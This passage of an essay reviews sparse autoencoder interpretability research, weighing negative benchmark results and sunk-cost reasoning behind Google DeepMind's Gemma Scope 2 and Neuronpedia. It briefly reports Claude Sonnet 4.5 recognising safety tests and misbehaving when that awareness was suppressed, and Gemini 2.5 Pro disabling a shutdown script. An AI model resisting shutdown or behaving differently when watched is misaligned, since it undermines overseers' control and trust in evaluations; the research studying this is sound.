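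Labels for latents from random models probably score well because language has readable structure. A random model still turns the same word into much the same activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that word, and a label such as "the word 'river'" will score well. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each latent. In trained models the number grew in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract ideas. In random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. SAEs had therefore captured something the models learned in training, but the standard labelling score didn't measure it.

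Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the SAE itself partly random. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, so that they could check which features each SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common.

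The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version where every feature was equally common. Among the public suites, Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, one of the three kinds that did badly, while Llama Scope used TopK in training. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, so these percentages don't estimate how much a public suite has missed.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, using real activations mostly from Gemma 2 2B. One version, which could adjust its decoder directions only slightly, nearly matched fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.87 on how well labels predicted activity, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for classification with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

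Directions allowed to move only "slightly" still had plenty of room to learn, though. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in this model's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Versions with the encoder or decoder completely fixed did clearly worse on most measures, explaining about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. They came close only in classification with a single latent, where a dictionary of more than 70,000 latents is likely to contain a useful one by luck.

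Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method, which seems right. Chanin (2026) reached a similar view in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the standard collection of tests, SAEBench. On two of its measures, some SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. The most reliable test in the audit was an adaptation of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, which SAEBench had since adopted. When Chanin reran it on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, the score varied by only about 0.2%, but even this test was poor at separating SAEs of similar design. Its stability makes the classification results of 2025 harder to dismiss as noise, although it doesn't resolve Marks's question about what they mean.

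### What the critics needed from the suites

Publishing weights should make it easier to prove a method wrong. A critic can skip training the SAEs, the most resource-intensive step, and use the time to make a good comparison. The method's supporters also can't blame the result on badly trained SAEs. The main negative tests only partly fit this argument.

| Test | Date | SAEs tested | Time since the suite's release |
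|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | January 2025 | Their own, on Pythia models | No suite used |
| Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | Gemma Scope, with Neuronpedia's labels | 6 months |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope | 7 and 4 months |
| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Gemma Scope, with and without further training | 8 months |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 2026 | Their own, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B | No suite used |

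AxBench best illustrates the argument. Its Stanford team had no part in building Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues explain that they preferred models with ready-made SAEs to reduce training costs, and they left out Gemma 2 27B because its latents had no public labels. Each example they generated cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 training examples for a concept cost less than a cent in total. Potts, a coauthor, later recalled that the team made AxBench in a few months on a very small budget.

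Wu and colleagues could probably have managed without Gemma Scope, since they needed SAEs for only four layers, and a university group can train a handful. Labeling thousands of latents would have been more trouble. But the biggest loss would have been credibility, because using Gemma Scope let them say that they had tested the best SAEs available for these models. Kantamneni and colleagues could go further because Gemma Scope has many versions for each layer. They compared these before the main experiment, found that less sparse SAEs made better probes, and used those. A critic who had trained only one SAE would have had no good answer to the suggestion that a different setting might have worked better.

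The test by Smith and colleagues is weaker evidence for the value of sharing, because their team had built Gemma Scope and could have run it even if Google had kept the weights private. Even Kantamneni and colleagues were not complete outsiders, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both Gemma Scope and the 113-task study.

The tests with random components did not need a published suite of SAEs, and one would not have helped much. Nobody has a reason to publish thousands of SAEs for a model with random parameters, and Korznikov and colleagues had to control the training themselves. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one A100 chip, so 60 of them, enough for three designs at five levels of sparsity in four versions each, would take one chip 30 days. That is about 0.4% of the chip-hours in Potts's estimate for Gemma Scope, although the chips differ. Both groups depended on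 other shared work, including open training code and automatic labelling methods. Heap and colleagues also used copies of the Pythia models saved before training began.

Critics could also find weaknesses without waiting for the large suites, by testing small public SAEs that had cost far less to make. In September 2024, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger reported that latents from open SAEs for GPT-2 Small were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography.

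Sharing also let researchers answer the critics quickly and with little computing power. Arad and colleagues published their reply four months after AxBench, using example passages from Neuronpedia. They tested the same Gemma Scope SAEs as Wu and colleagues, so better training can't explain their improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment for most Stack Exchange sites within 24 hours on a single H100 machine, and for some sites on a gaming graphics card. They used sparser SAEs from other layers of the suite, which makes their comparison less direct, though they found that the extra sparsity made little difference to steering.

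Two of the three tests with public weights used only Gemma Scope, as did both replies, so a flaw specific to Gemma Scope could look like a flaw in SAEs generally. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their core results with Llama Scope, which has a different design and was built by a different team.

Nobody knows when the same tests would have appeared without public weights, but sharing them probably saved months rather than years. By early 2025 the method was popular enough to attract critics, and the cost of training SAEs would not have stopped them, since some groups trained their own.

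### Whose criticism counted

Potts argued in 2026 that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until prominent insiders began to voice doubts, and that opinion then turned against SAEs much more than the evidence justified. Potts has a stake in this claim, since AxBench was one of the evaluations that the field supposedly ignored. Potts was also an early sceptic, and called the rush towards SAEs premature on 5 August 2024, less than a week after Gemma Scope came out.

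The claim is hard to test because AxBench and the 113-task study came out only a month or two before Smith and colleagues announced their retreat from SAE research. If attitudes changed that spring, either the insiders' announcement or the third bad result in three months could have been the cause. Potts offers no survey or count of papers that would show which it was.

Smith and colleagues' account suggests that outside criticism influenced them. They found their probing results disheartening, but those results alone were not enough to make them change course, and they cited work by Wu, Kantamneni and others among their reasons for doing so. Potts could still be right about other researchers, since someone who had ignored a benchmark from Stanford might well have listened when the builders of Gemma Scope reported that their own SAEs had lost to a linear probe.

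## Sunk cost and the sound reasons to reuse a paid-for tool

When SAEs performed worse than linear probes in early 2025, Google had already paid for Gemma Scope, and anyone could download it for free. People may have kept using it because so much money and work had gone into it, which is a poor reason, or because it was ready to use, which can be a good one. It's hard for outsiders to tell which reason applied, since both result from the same spending.

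The usual rule in economics is to choose the option with the highest value of

$$\text{expected benefit} - \text{cost still to come}$$

The formula leaves out past spending because no choice can recover it. But past spending can still affect the terms the formula includes. Once a suite exists, nobody has to pay to train it again, so future costs are lower. Someone who reuses a suite for this reason is following the rule.

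Biologists have had a similar argument about parents. Robert Trivers's analysis in 1972 implied that a parent short of food should favour its older offspring because it has invested more in them. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle replied in 1976 that older offspring are a better prospect because they need less further investment. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes an experiment that distinguished between the two explanations. Some mother mice nursed eight pups for eight days, then lost four a few hours before a strange male entered the cage. They defended their litters no more fiercely than mothers who had only ever had four pups, while mothers who still had eight fought harder.

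### An invented example

In a made-up example, a suite cost $300,000 to build, and a team wants to know why a model gives some users worse answers. Using the suite would cost another $20,000, mostly in salaries, and produce results worth $70,000. A linear probe would cost $5,000 and produce results worth $50,000.

| Option | Value of results | Cost still to come | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the existing suite | $70,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
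| Train a linear probe | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Build a suite for this project alone | $70,000 | $320,000 | −$250,000 |
| Use the existing suite, if its results are worth less | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The team should use the suite because it is $5,000 better than the probe. If the suite's results were worth only $60,000, the probe would be better by the same amount. Neither answer would change if the suite had cost $3 million.

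The $300,000 matters again when a new model comes out and the old weights don't fit it. Each project that uses a suite has a net value of $50,000, but the same project would be worth $45,000 with probes. A new suite therefore adds only $5,000 per project, and it would take 60 projects to break even. Counting the full $50,000 would wrongly put that number at six. The number would be much lower than 60 if some projects were impossible with a probe, for instance because nobody knew which concept to look for. The case for a replacement depends mostly on how many such projects there are, and the popularity of the old suite is weak evidence about that.

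*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives a historical example of the same reasoning. In the 1880s Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity. Edison found that making 25% more lamps would raise the total cost by only 2%. If 100 lamps had cost $100, 125 would cost $102, or 8 cents for each extra lamp. He sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the average cost but much more than the added cost, and made money. Building a second factory to sell lamps at that price would have been foolish.

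In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody offers a way to check one's motives. On his account, you honour sunk costs if you choose one option but would have chosen another had you not already spent the money, all else being equal. Someone who drags themselves to the opera because they paid $100 for the ticket, but would have stayed at home if they had found it in the street, is honouring a sunk cost. Someone who has a ticket and wants to go isn't honouring a sunk cost just because they would have refused to pay $1,000 at the door.

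Most people who use the public SAE suites paid nothing for the weights, so Google's spending isn't a loss they need to recover. They may still have sunk costs of their own, such as months spent learning to work with SAEs.

### What the experiments found

In the best-known field experiment on sunk costs, Arkes and Blumer had a university theatre's ticket seller randomly charge the first 60 season-ticket buyers either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly.

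These results are weaker than their fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and a discount of $7 had no more effect than one of $2. The differences were significant only on a one-sided test, which requires predicting in advance which group will use more tickets. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski) calls the effect "empirically elusive" and argues that giving people discounts may be a poor way to look for it.

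Arkes and Blumer also gave students imaginary decisions. In one, an airline has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect, and the project is 90% complete when a competitor launches a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the money. When the airline had not yet started, only 10 of 60 would spend its last $1 million on such a plane.

The comparison has a flaw that matters for SAEs. In the first version, a little more money buys a $10 million plane, while in the second it buys a $1 million plane, which might be worse. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the second version with a $10 million budget, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But these students had to spend the full $10 million, so nobody without a sunk cost had the chance to finish an expensive plane cheaply. Some of the 41 may therefore have been responding to the low cost of finishing. This probably doesn't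 explain the whole gap, since the competitor's plane was faster and far more economical.

Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, and 33 chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. In a later version of the story, the students had won a free trip and could choose which one, and 44 of 86 still chose the more expensive trip. Sunk cost can't explain that choice, because nobody in this version had spent anything. The students may have assumed that a more expensive trip must be better, even though the story said they would enjoy the cheaper one more. People who download a suite for free could make a similar mistake if they take what it cost to build as a sign of quality.

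A story about a printing company is closer to the choice between an old research tool and a better one. In one version, the company has just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, and in the other it has spent the money on a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offers it a press for $10,000 that is 50% faster than its current one and costs half as much to run. 49 of 64 students would take the offer if the company had bought trucks, but only 43 of 81 would if it had bought a press. Some of those who refused said they already had a good, expensive press.

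Learning about sunk costs didn't seem to help. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, and 20 of 61 chose the $100 trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

Researchers who study *escalation of commitment* test whether people put more into a failing project when they started it themselves. In the classic experiment, which Barry Staw published in 1976, business students made investment decisions for a company. Students who felt responsible for a choice that had lost money then invested more in it than students whose choice had done well. Later experiments usually compare people who made the first decision with people who inherited it, because the second group should judge it more impartially.

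Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's replication database lists one mixed result and one failure. In the failed attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues found that 365 people simply invested more in more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (2020), Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found no ordinary sunk cost bias when people chose whether to continue a project they had already put money into.

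Sunk cost bias occurs in some settings, but not reliably enough to infer it just because researchers kept working with SAEs after the setbacks.

### When past costs deserve attention

Some economists and philosophers argue that it can be rational to consider past costs. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives three kinds of reason: past costs can carry information, affect a reputation, or leave someone with too little money or time to start again.

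Past spending can be informative, most clearly when a project's total cost is unknown. A team that has spent a lot without finishing may be close to the end, or it may have learned that the job is harder than it thought. Past spending is uninformative only in the special case where the chance of finishing with the next dollar stays the same however much has been spent.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method can do some task. If it can, each $100,000 of research has a 50% chance of getting it to work. The first $100,000 therefore has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the chance for the next $100,000 falls to about 17%, and after two it falls to 10%, because each failure makes it more likely that the method can't do the task. Money spent without success is then a reason to stop. A half-trained suite of SAEs is different, because the builders know roughly how much work is left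 and each completed layer reduces it. Someone who points to the money already invested in SAEs should therefore say whether they mean building a suite or finding an important use for one, which isn't predictable in the same way.

Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely suggest in *Mnemonomics* (2011) that people can treat a past cost as evidence of a reason they have forgotten. Someone who paid a lot for something presumably had high hopes for it. This is a sensible habit for people with limited memories, but it is less relevant to the public suites, because the builders published their reasons and anyone can check whether those reasons still hold.

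Limited time can also justify staying with a familiar tool. A doctoral student with six months left may not be able to learn a new method and still finish a thesis. With five years left, the same student could learn the method and use it in many projects. This reason fits the ordinary rule, because the time needed to learn the new method has not yet been spent.

Reputation is a more troublesome reason to reuse a tool. Doody argues that people reasonably want to tell a plausible and flattering story about their past decisions, because others prefer teammates who make good choices. Continuing a project can hide that starting it was a mistake. Even if Doody is right, the argument shows only that continuing can be rational for the person who does it. A new use for an old tool could protect its builder's reputation and still waste other people's time.

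The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a less self-interested defence in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), which is that what we do now can change the significance of what people did earlier. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), Kelly writes that if others have made great sacrifices for some valuable goal, one might prefer "that their sacrifices not be in vain". This preference is about the past, but a person can satisfy it only by acting now, so it isn't obviously a mistake in reasoning.

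The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004) responded in *Sunk Costs* that it is hard to decide which past actions are worth redeeming. For SAEs, I think the goal matters more than the tool. If people built the suites to make AI safer, a linear probe that catches more harmful requests serves their goal better than an SAE that catches fewer. Applying the SAE in an unrelated field may keep the weights in use, but it does little for that goal. The suites have already helped show researchers where the method fails, so the effort would not have been wasted even if nobody used them again.

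A newer defence starts from the fact that people often can't rank their options. According to IESE, a business school, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that someone who has made a choice without a clear preference can have good reason to stick with it, for the sake of consistency. A researcher might not know whether a readable explanation is worth more than a slightly better detector. If that researcher has already picked SAEs, switching methods every few months would gain them little. The argument doesn't apply to a team that only wants the better detector, because that team can measure which method detects better.

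### Switching costs and option value

Two other considerations often look like sunk cost to outsiders. A *switching cost* is what it would take to move to another method, such as the time needed to rewrite code, learn new software and redo old results for comparison. *Option value* is the benefit of being able to decide later, when one knows more. Both belong in the decision because they concern the future.

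Suppose it costs $2,000 a year to keep a suite online, and each year someone has a 5% chance of finding a use for it worth $50,000 more than the alternatives. The average benefit is $2,500 a year, so the suite is worth keeping even though in most years nobody will find such a use. Uncertainty raises the value of an option because its owner can take advantage of good surprises and ignore bad ones. But this calculation only justifies keeping the files, not starting a project with them today, and the chance of a valuable use will probably fall as the model gets older.

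| Consideration | Should it affect the choice? | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | No, except as evidence about the future | Of two equally skilled teams with the same access to a suite, the team that paid for it uses it more |
| Switching cost | Yes | Experienced SAE users stay with SAEs while newcomers choose other methods, and the gap shrinks when someone publishes a good tutorial or conversion tool |
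| Option value | Yes | People keep a suite available but wait for a particular development before starting new work with it, and drop it if the development never comes |

None of these signs is conclusive. The team that paid for a suite usually knows it better than outsiders do, so a fair comparison requires people outside the team with similar skills, who may be hard to find. Newcomers may also choose different methods because they study different questions.

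The supersonic airliner Concorde, the most famous example of a sunk cost, is a less clear case than it looks. Branwen quotes an account in which the British government privately considered the plane a commercial disaster, but political and legal problems made it impossible for either Britain or France to pull out. To the extent that pulling out would have been expensive, the governments were responding to a future cost. Branwen suspects that many striking cases in large organisations come more from pressures like these, or from officials protecting their own interests, than from a cognitive bias.

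### Three ways the reasoning goes wrong

Even if a team leaves past spending out of its calculation, that spending can still raise its estimate of how well the method works. In the airline experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the chance that the plane would make money. Students whose company had already spent about $9 million gave an average of 41%, about a fifth higher than the 34% given by students whose company had spent nothing. In the invented example, a team that overestimates a $60,000 result by a fifth will value it at $72,000 and choose the suite when it should have chosen the probe.

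The mistake may come from how people judge evidence rather than which evidence they look for. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran four experiments on people who had received bad news about an investment. People responsible for the original decision did not seek out more favourable information than others did, but they evaluated the information they had in a way that favoured investing more, which explained part of their extra spending. An SAE team could therefore run all the right baselines and still be too quick to explain away results where a baseline beats the SAE. The team could guard against this by agreeing before the test what result would count against the method, or by having someone with no stake in the suite interpret the result.

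Another mistake is to count only the user's own costs. Downloading a suite is free, but researchers spend months on the project, reviewers have to assess it, and other teams may need to build the strong baseline that the original study left out. Suppose that in the invented example each SAE project takes up $8,000 of other people's time, and each probe project $1,000. The SAE's net value falls to $42,000 and the probe's to $44,000. The user still prefers the SAE, by $5,000, although the field as a whole would be $2,000 better off with the probe. Effects on other people can also favor the SAE, for example if an SAE project produces better labels that everyone else can use.

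The calculation can also be right for the options considered but omit a better one. Someone who starts with a suite and asks what it can do will probably stop at the first task where it works. Suppose this is the project worth $50,000, and the researcher checks that a probe would be worth only $45,000. That comparison is fair, but it covers only one task. The researcher might have found a different problem, on which SAEs are useless and a simple experiment would be worth $80,000. Testing more baselines on the original task would never reveal that problem. To find it, the researcher would have to list the problems worth solving before looking at which tools are free.

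## Why builders and platform maintainers carried on after the setback

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope team advised interpretability researchers to choose an important problem first, then try the simplest methods on it. Less than three weeks later, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger set of free SAEs, with a list of problems people might use it on. Neuronpedia also kept going after the disappointments of 2025, but it increasingly hosted methods that don't use SAEs.

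### What the team decided in March 2025

Smith and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would make models broadly easy to interpret, and they thought the field's large investment made most sense if that happened. Once it looked unlikely, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring mysterious failures, and planned to keep them as one tool among several.

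Smith and colleagues had a small example from their own work. The harmful and harmless prompts in their probing experiment came from different collections with different formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, so a classifier could have learned to detect brackets instead of harmful intent. Probes on a few SAE latents made the problem easy to see, and the team fixed it. But they thought they could plausibly have found it without SAEs given more time, since Kantamneni's team had shown that simpler methods could do similar work.

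They recommended that anyone continuing with SAEs spend less time on reconstructing activations more accurately and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They also asked whether someone could find a much cheaper way to train SAEs of acceptable quality. If SAEs were just a rough tool, the savings might justify using somewhat worse ones.

A commenter on the post compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which give a useful first look at data but often divide it in odd ways. The commenter doubted that SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't require "paying a large up-front cost". This is a good objection to training an SAE for one project, but it matters much less to someone who can download one. A team could therefore think that SAEs are only modestly useful and still see a point in publishing a good set for everyone.

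Smith and colleagues also said they might return to SAE research if they saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or significant progress on the method's core problems. When Gemma Scope 2 came out, the team gave neither as a reason and said it still hoped the suite would be useful to the community.

### The reasoning of December 2025

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the team's approach after it gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Its main aim was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, to turn out well. Under this approach, a project should have a "North Star", which is a meaningful step towards that aim, and a "proxy task", which is an objective test on today's models that shows whether the project is making progress.

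The team used its own SAE research as an example of what goes wrong without such tests. It had spent much of 2024 trying to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity without knowing how useful the improvement would be, and now thought it had made significant tactical errors. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post came out, Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of 2024. The work became more productive when the team asked what it could do with SAEs. SAEs were "pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations, but probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

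Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, made one of the discoveries it cited as unexpected. While using SAEs to study hallucinations, they found latents that seemed to show whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing in the text. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of declining to give one, or respond "I don't know" to a simple question. Lieberum and colleagues had thanked both researchers for testing the first Gemma Scope before its release, so the team had seen firsthand how outsiders might use a suite.

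Its main counterexample came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in safety tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this very simple method, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from such an abstract concept.

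In the same post, Google DeepMind wrote that it had deprioritised SAE research because the method did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. But the team also recognised that the simplest method depends on what a researcher already has, so someone with trained cross-layer transcoders and an easy way to trace circuits should treat them as a standard tool. This follows the ordinary rule of counting only the work still to be done. The team also welcomed new infrastructure and datasets that would speed up later work, once researchers had identified what was holding them back. Together, these two points come close to justifying Gemma Scope 2.

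### What the new suite took from earlier work

The six people who wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper had all signed the March post, and the new suite used several of its ideas. The team used Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as a recent reason for optimism, and trained the chat SAEs as they had recommended.

A third idea was a training penalty to suppress latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which tend to be hard to interpret. The team described it in March but warned that it might only split each of these latents into several rarer ones that are just as obscure. When a reader questioned the idea, someone replied on the team's behalf that they would probably have checked it further if they were continuing with SAE work. Google DeepMind then used a modified version in Gemma Scope 2 and found that an aggressive setting could remove every latent active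 on more than 10% of tokens.

Although the old training code made the new suite easier to build, the team also did a lot of new work, especially on models that span several layers. It first tried to initialize these by joining SAEs from different layers, but several layers often had a latent for much the same concept. The team therefore developed a procedure that goes through the layers in order and, for each latent it picks, rules out the most similar ones in later layers. Just running the old code on new models would not have required this procedure.

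The March suggestion about cheaper training had less influence. Google DeepMind used its savings to make a bigger and more complicated suite rather than a similar one at lower cost.

Google released the Gemma 3 models in March 2025, the same month that Smith and colleagues announced they were stepping back from SAE research. The team may have had earlier access to the models, but it probably did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2 after the announcement. If so, it was not just finishing a project that was nearly done when it got the bad results.

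### Why release Gemma Scope 2?

The simplest explanation is that people were using the first suite. Google DeepMind said it was encouraged by the surge of work with SAEs and the quality of research based on that suite. The second suite's contents fit this explanation. The first suite had transcoders for only its smallest model, and chat SAEs for only three layers of one model. The second has transcoders for every layer and a chat version of every SAE, which suits researchers who want to trace circuits or study chatbots.

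High demand for SAEs is not independent evidence that they are useful, because the first suite was free and may have created much of the demand. If builders count every paper that used the old suite as a reason to make a new one, they could keep making new ones even if a simpler method could have worked for most of those papers. Better evidence would come from researchers who had tried simpler methods first, or who cared enough about SAEs to train their own.

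Having the old code and people who knew how to use it made the project easier, but that doesn't explain why the team wanted another suite. If easy reuse had been the main attraction, the team would probably have released the single-layer SAEs, which used much of the old setup, and left out the difficult multi-layer models.

A large free release is also good publicity. Google DeepMind's blog post said that, to the company's knowledge, Gemma Scope 2 was the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The post compared the suite to a microscope but did not mention that the team had stepped back from SAE research. The announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, mentioned the step back in its opening summary. The prospect of publicity may have made it easier to get computing time approved.

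Reputation explains the researchers' own choices less convincingly. The team had publicly described its past mistakes twice before releasing the suite, so Doody's argument about hiding mistakes hardly applies. The team also denied adopting its pragmatic strategy to prove itself useful to Google, writing that it had a lot of autonomy. That denial isn't strong evidence, since a team under pressure might say the same.

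The team may also have sincerely believed that SAEs are good for exploration. It had said so in March, before it had a new suite to promote. Its work in 2025 offers a weak test of that belief. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. After the team clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied. The team didn't need SAEs for this, but it also had no public suite for Gemini, and methods that use a model's internals took substantial resources to apply to it. A fairer test would be whether the team starts with Gemma Scope 2 when a Gemma 3 model behaves strangely.

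The researchers largely stopped trying to improve SAEs, which one would not expect if they had been clinging to a sunk cost. Callum McDougall, who did most of the work on the second suite, was not an author of the first Gemma Scope paper, so he had less reason to defend the project. This counts slightly against the sunk-cost explanation, although the other five authors had worked on the first suite.

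Demand from users and a belief in exploratory research are enough to explain the release of Gemma Scope 2, and the existing code made it easier. The team's internal plans could change this judgement, for instance by showing that publicity determined the size of the suite, and so could its behaviour with later models. The Gemma 4 SAEs on Neuronpedia are Chanin's, not Google DeepMind's. If the team decides that a third suite isn't worth making, that would be good evidence that it judges each suite on its merits. It may be too early to tell, though, since Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after Gemma 3.

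### How release papers suggest new uses

Nanda wrote a list of 25 open problems for the first Gemma Scope paper. The second paper has a similar list of 22, which Google DeepMind says reflects how its views have changed.

| Subject | 2024 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Practical uses | Four suggestions, with a heading that calls for fair baselines | Seven suggestions, including new ones about hidden goals, misleading patterns in data and failures of reasoning |
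| Testing SAEs | Asks whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts | Drops this question and asks for tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines |
| Tracing circuits | How does Gemma 2 2B do addition? | How does Gemma 3 4B do addition, and is it the method that Anthropic found in its own model? |
| Improving SAEs | Three questions about better designs | No such category |

Some of the changes follow directly from the setbacks. The team no longer expected to find a model's true concepts and was less interested in new SAE designs. It was more interested in debugging strange behaviour and in auditing games, where some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. Other problems stayed much the same. Both lists include using SAEs to find new jailbreaks and comparing SAE steering with steering vectors, even though AxBench had made that comparison in the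 meantime. The question about addition changed only in using a newer model and adding a follow-up.

The lists take very little effort to write and can save a student weeks of looking for a topic. But they start with a tool and suggest uses for it, while in December 2025 the team recommended starting with a problem and then choosing a tool. Someone who followed that advice to reduce hallucinations would try prompts and probes first and might never need an SAE, an option that is easy to miss when the topic comes from the Gemma Scope 2 list and the method is already chosen.

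The new list's requirement for comparisons with simple baselines partly guards against this. In 2024 that requirement was in the heading above all the practical suggestions, but in 2025 it became a separate item in the section on testing SAEs, so a reader who goes straight to the item on jailbreaks could miss it.

Announcements for the general public suggest uses more loosely. Google DeepMind (2024) hoped that people would use the first suite to study chain-of-thought reasoning and tackle hallucinations and jailbreaks. Its post about Gemma Scope 2 added sycophancy and the auditing of AI agents. Yet the team had written earlier that month that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning. That could be a good reason to study agents, but the post left out how difficult the team expected it to be.

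The Llama Scope paper lists research directions for its SAEs, explicitly following the Gemma Scope paper. The team also hoped that shared SAEs would become a "common language" for researchers, which requires many people to use the same suite. Builders therefore have a reason to suggest a wide range of uses, even if they don't know which will work.

### How Neuronpedia changed its purpose

Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from OpenAI and from Neuroscope, an earlier collection by Nanda. He soon turned the site into a role-playing game where players earned rewards for explaining what neurons responded to and checking other people's explanations. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and Lin reported that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

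Neuronpedia had SAEs on its site before its game closed. When a 2023 post introduced the game, the site already had about 3,000 usable SAE latents from Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart. Lin valued them because they were less likely than neurons to have several unrelated meanings. The long-term plan was to let anyone upload a language model and have the site do all the interpretability work, including writing and scoring explanations.

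In early 2024 Lin closed the game and focused on helping researchers who used SAEs. Joseph Bloom, a researcher who had trained SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, had suggested the change. Lin later said that the game served only one part of one research question. When Neuronpedia relaunched as an SAE platform, it had pages for more than 600,000 latents and let visitors test them on their own text.

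In the relaunch post, Lin and Bloom addressed what would happen "if SAEs suck". They hoped the platform would help people find out quickly if they did, perhaps by comparing SAEs with other techniques. They expected some of their tools to be useless or to stop being useful soon, and thought the platform would be doing well if it kept making itself obsolete.

This was about a year before the main negative results, which Neuronpedia later helped publicise. Its releases include AxBench, whose full title includes the claim that simple baselines outperform SAEs. To host it, Neuronpedia added a way to browse and search "concepts" as an alternative to SAE latents, which suggests the team was not set on protecting SAEs.

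Lin released the platform's code in the same month that Smith and colleagues announced their retreat, but their announcement can't have prompted the decision, because the release took two months to prepare. Lin made the code public mainly because researchers kept needing new functions and the team was too small to build them all. Researchers could then add support for their own methods.

By autumn 2026 the site featured several methods that don't rely on SAEs:

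- **Natural Language Autoencoders** translate a model's activations into plain English.
- **The Jacobian Lens** shows which concepts a model has in mind at each token.
- **The Assistant Axis** tracks how far a model drifts from its usual character as an assistant.
- **HeadVis** lets people explore attention heads.

These were four of the nine featured releases. Of the other five, three were SAE collections or tests and two were about tracing circuits. In its documentation, Neuronpedia now offers to host whatever research groups release, "like SAEs, a new lens, or a new method".

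Neuronpedia has added other methods, but SAEs are still a large part of the site. Most of the 35 releases on its home page are SAEs or transcoders. Decode Research, an organisation that supports the platform, is credited with the 2026 Neuronpedia release of SAEs for Gemma 4.

### Who pays for Neuronpedia

The platform has always needed new money, and its description of itself has changed with each stage.

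| Period | Main purpose | Known support | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neuron reference and game | A three-month grant, a small Manifund grant and Lin's own money | Let the public explain neurons and learn about AI safety |
| 2024 | SAE platform | Lin's own money, then a year's funding from the Long Term Future Fund | Speed up research with SAEs |
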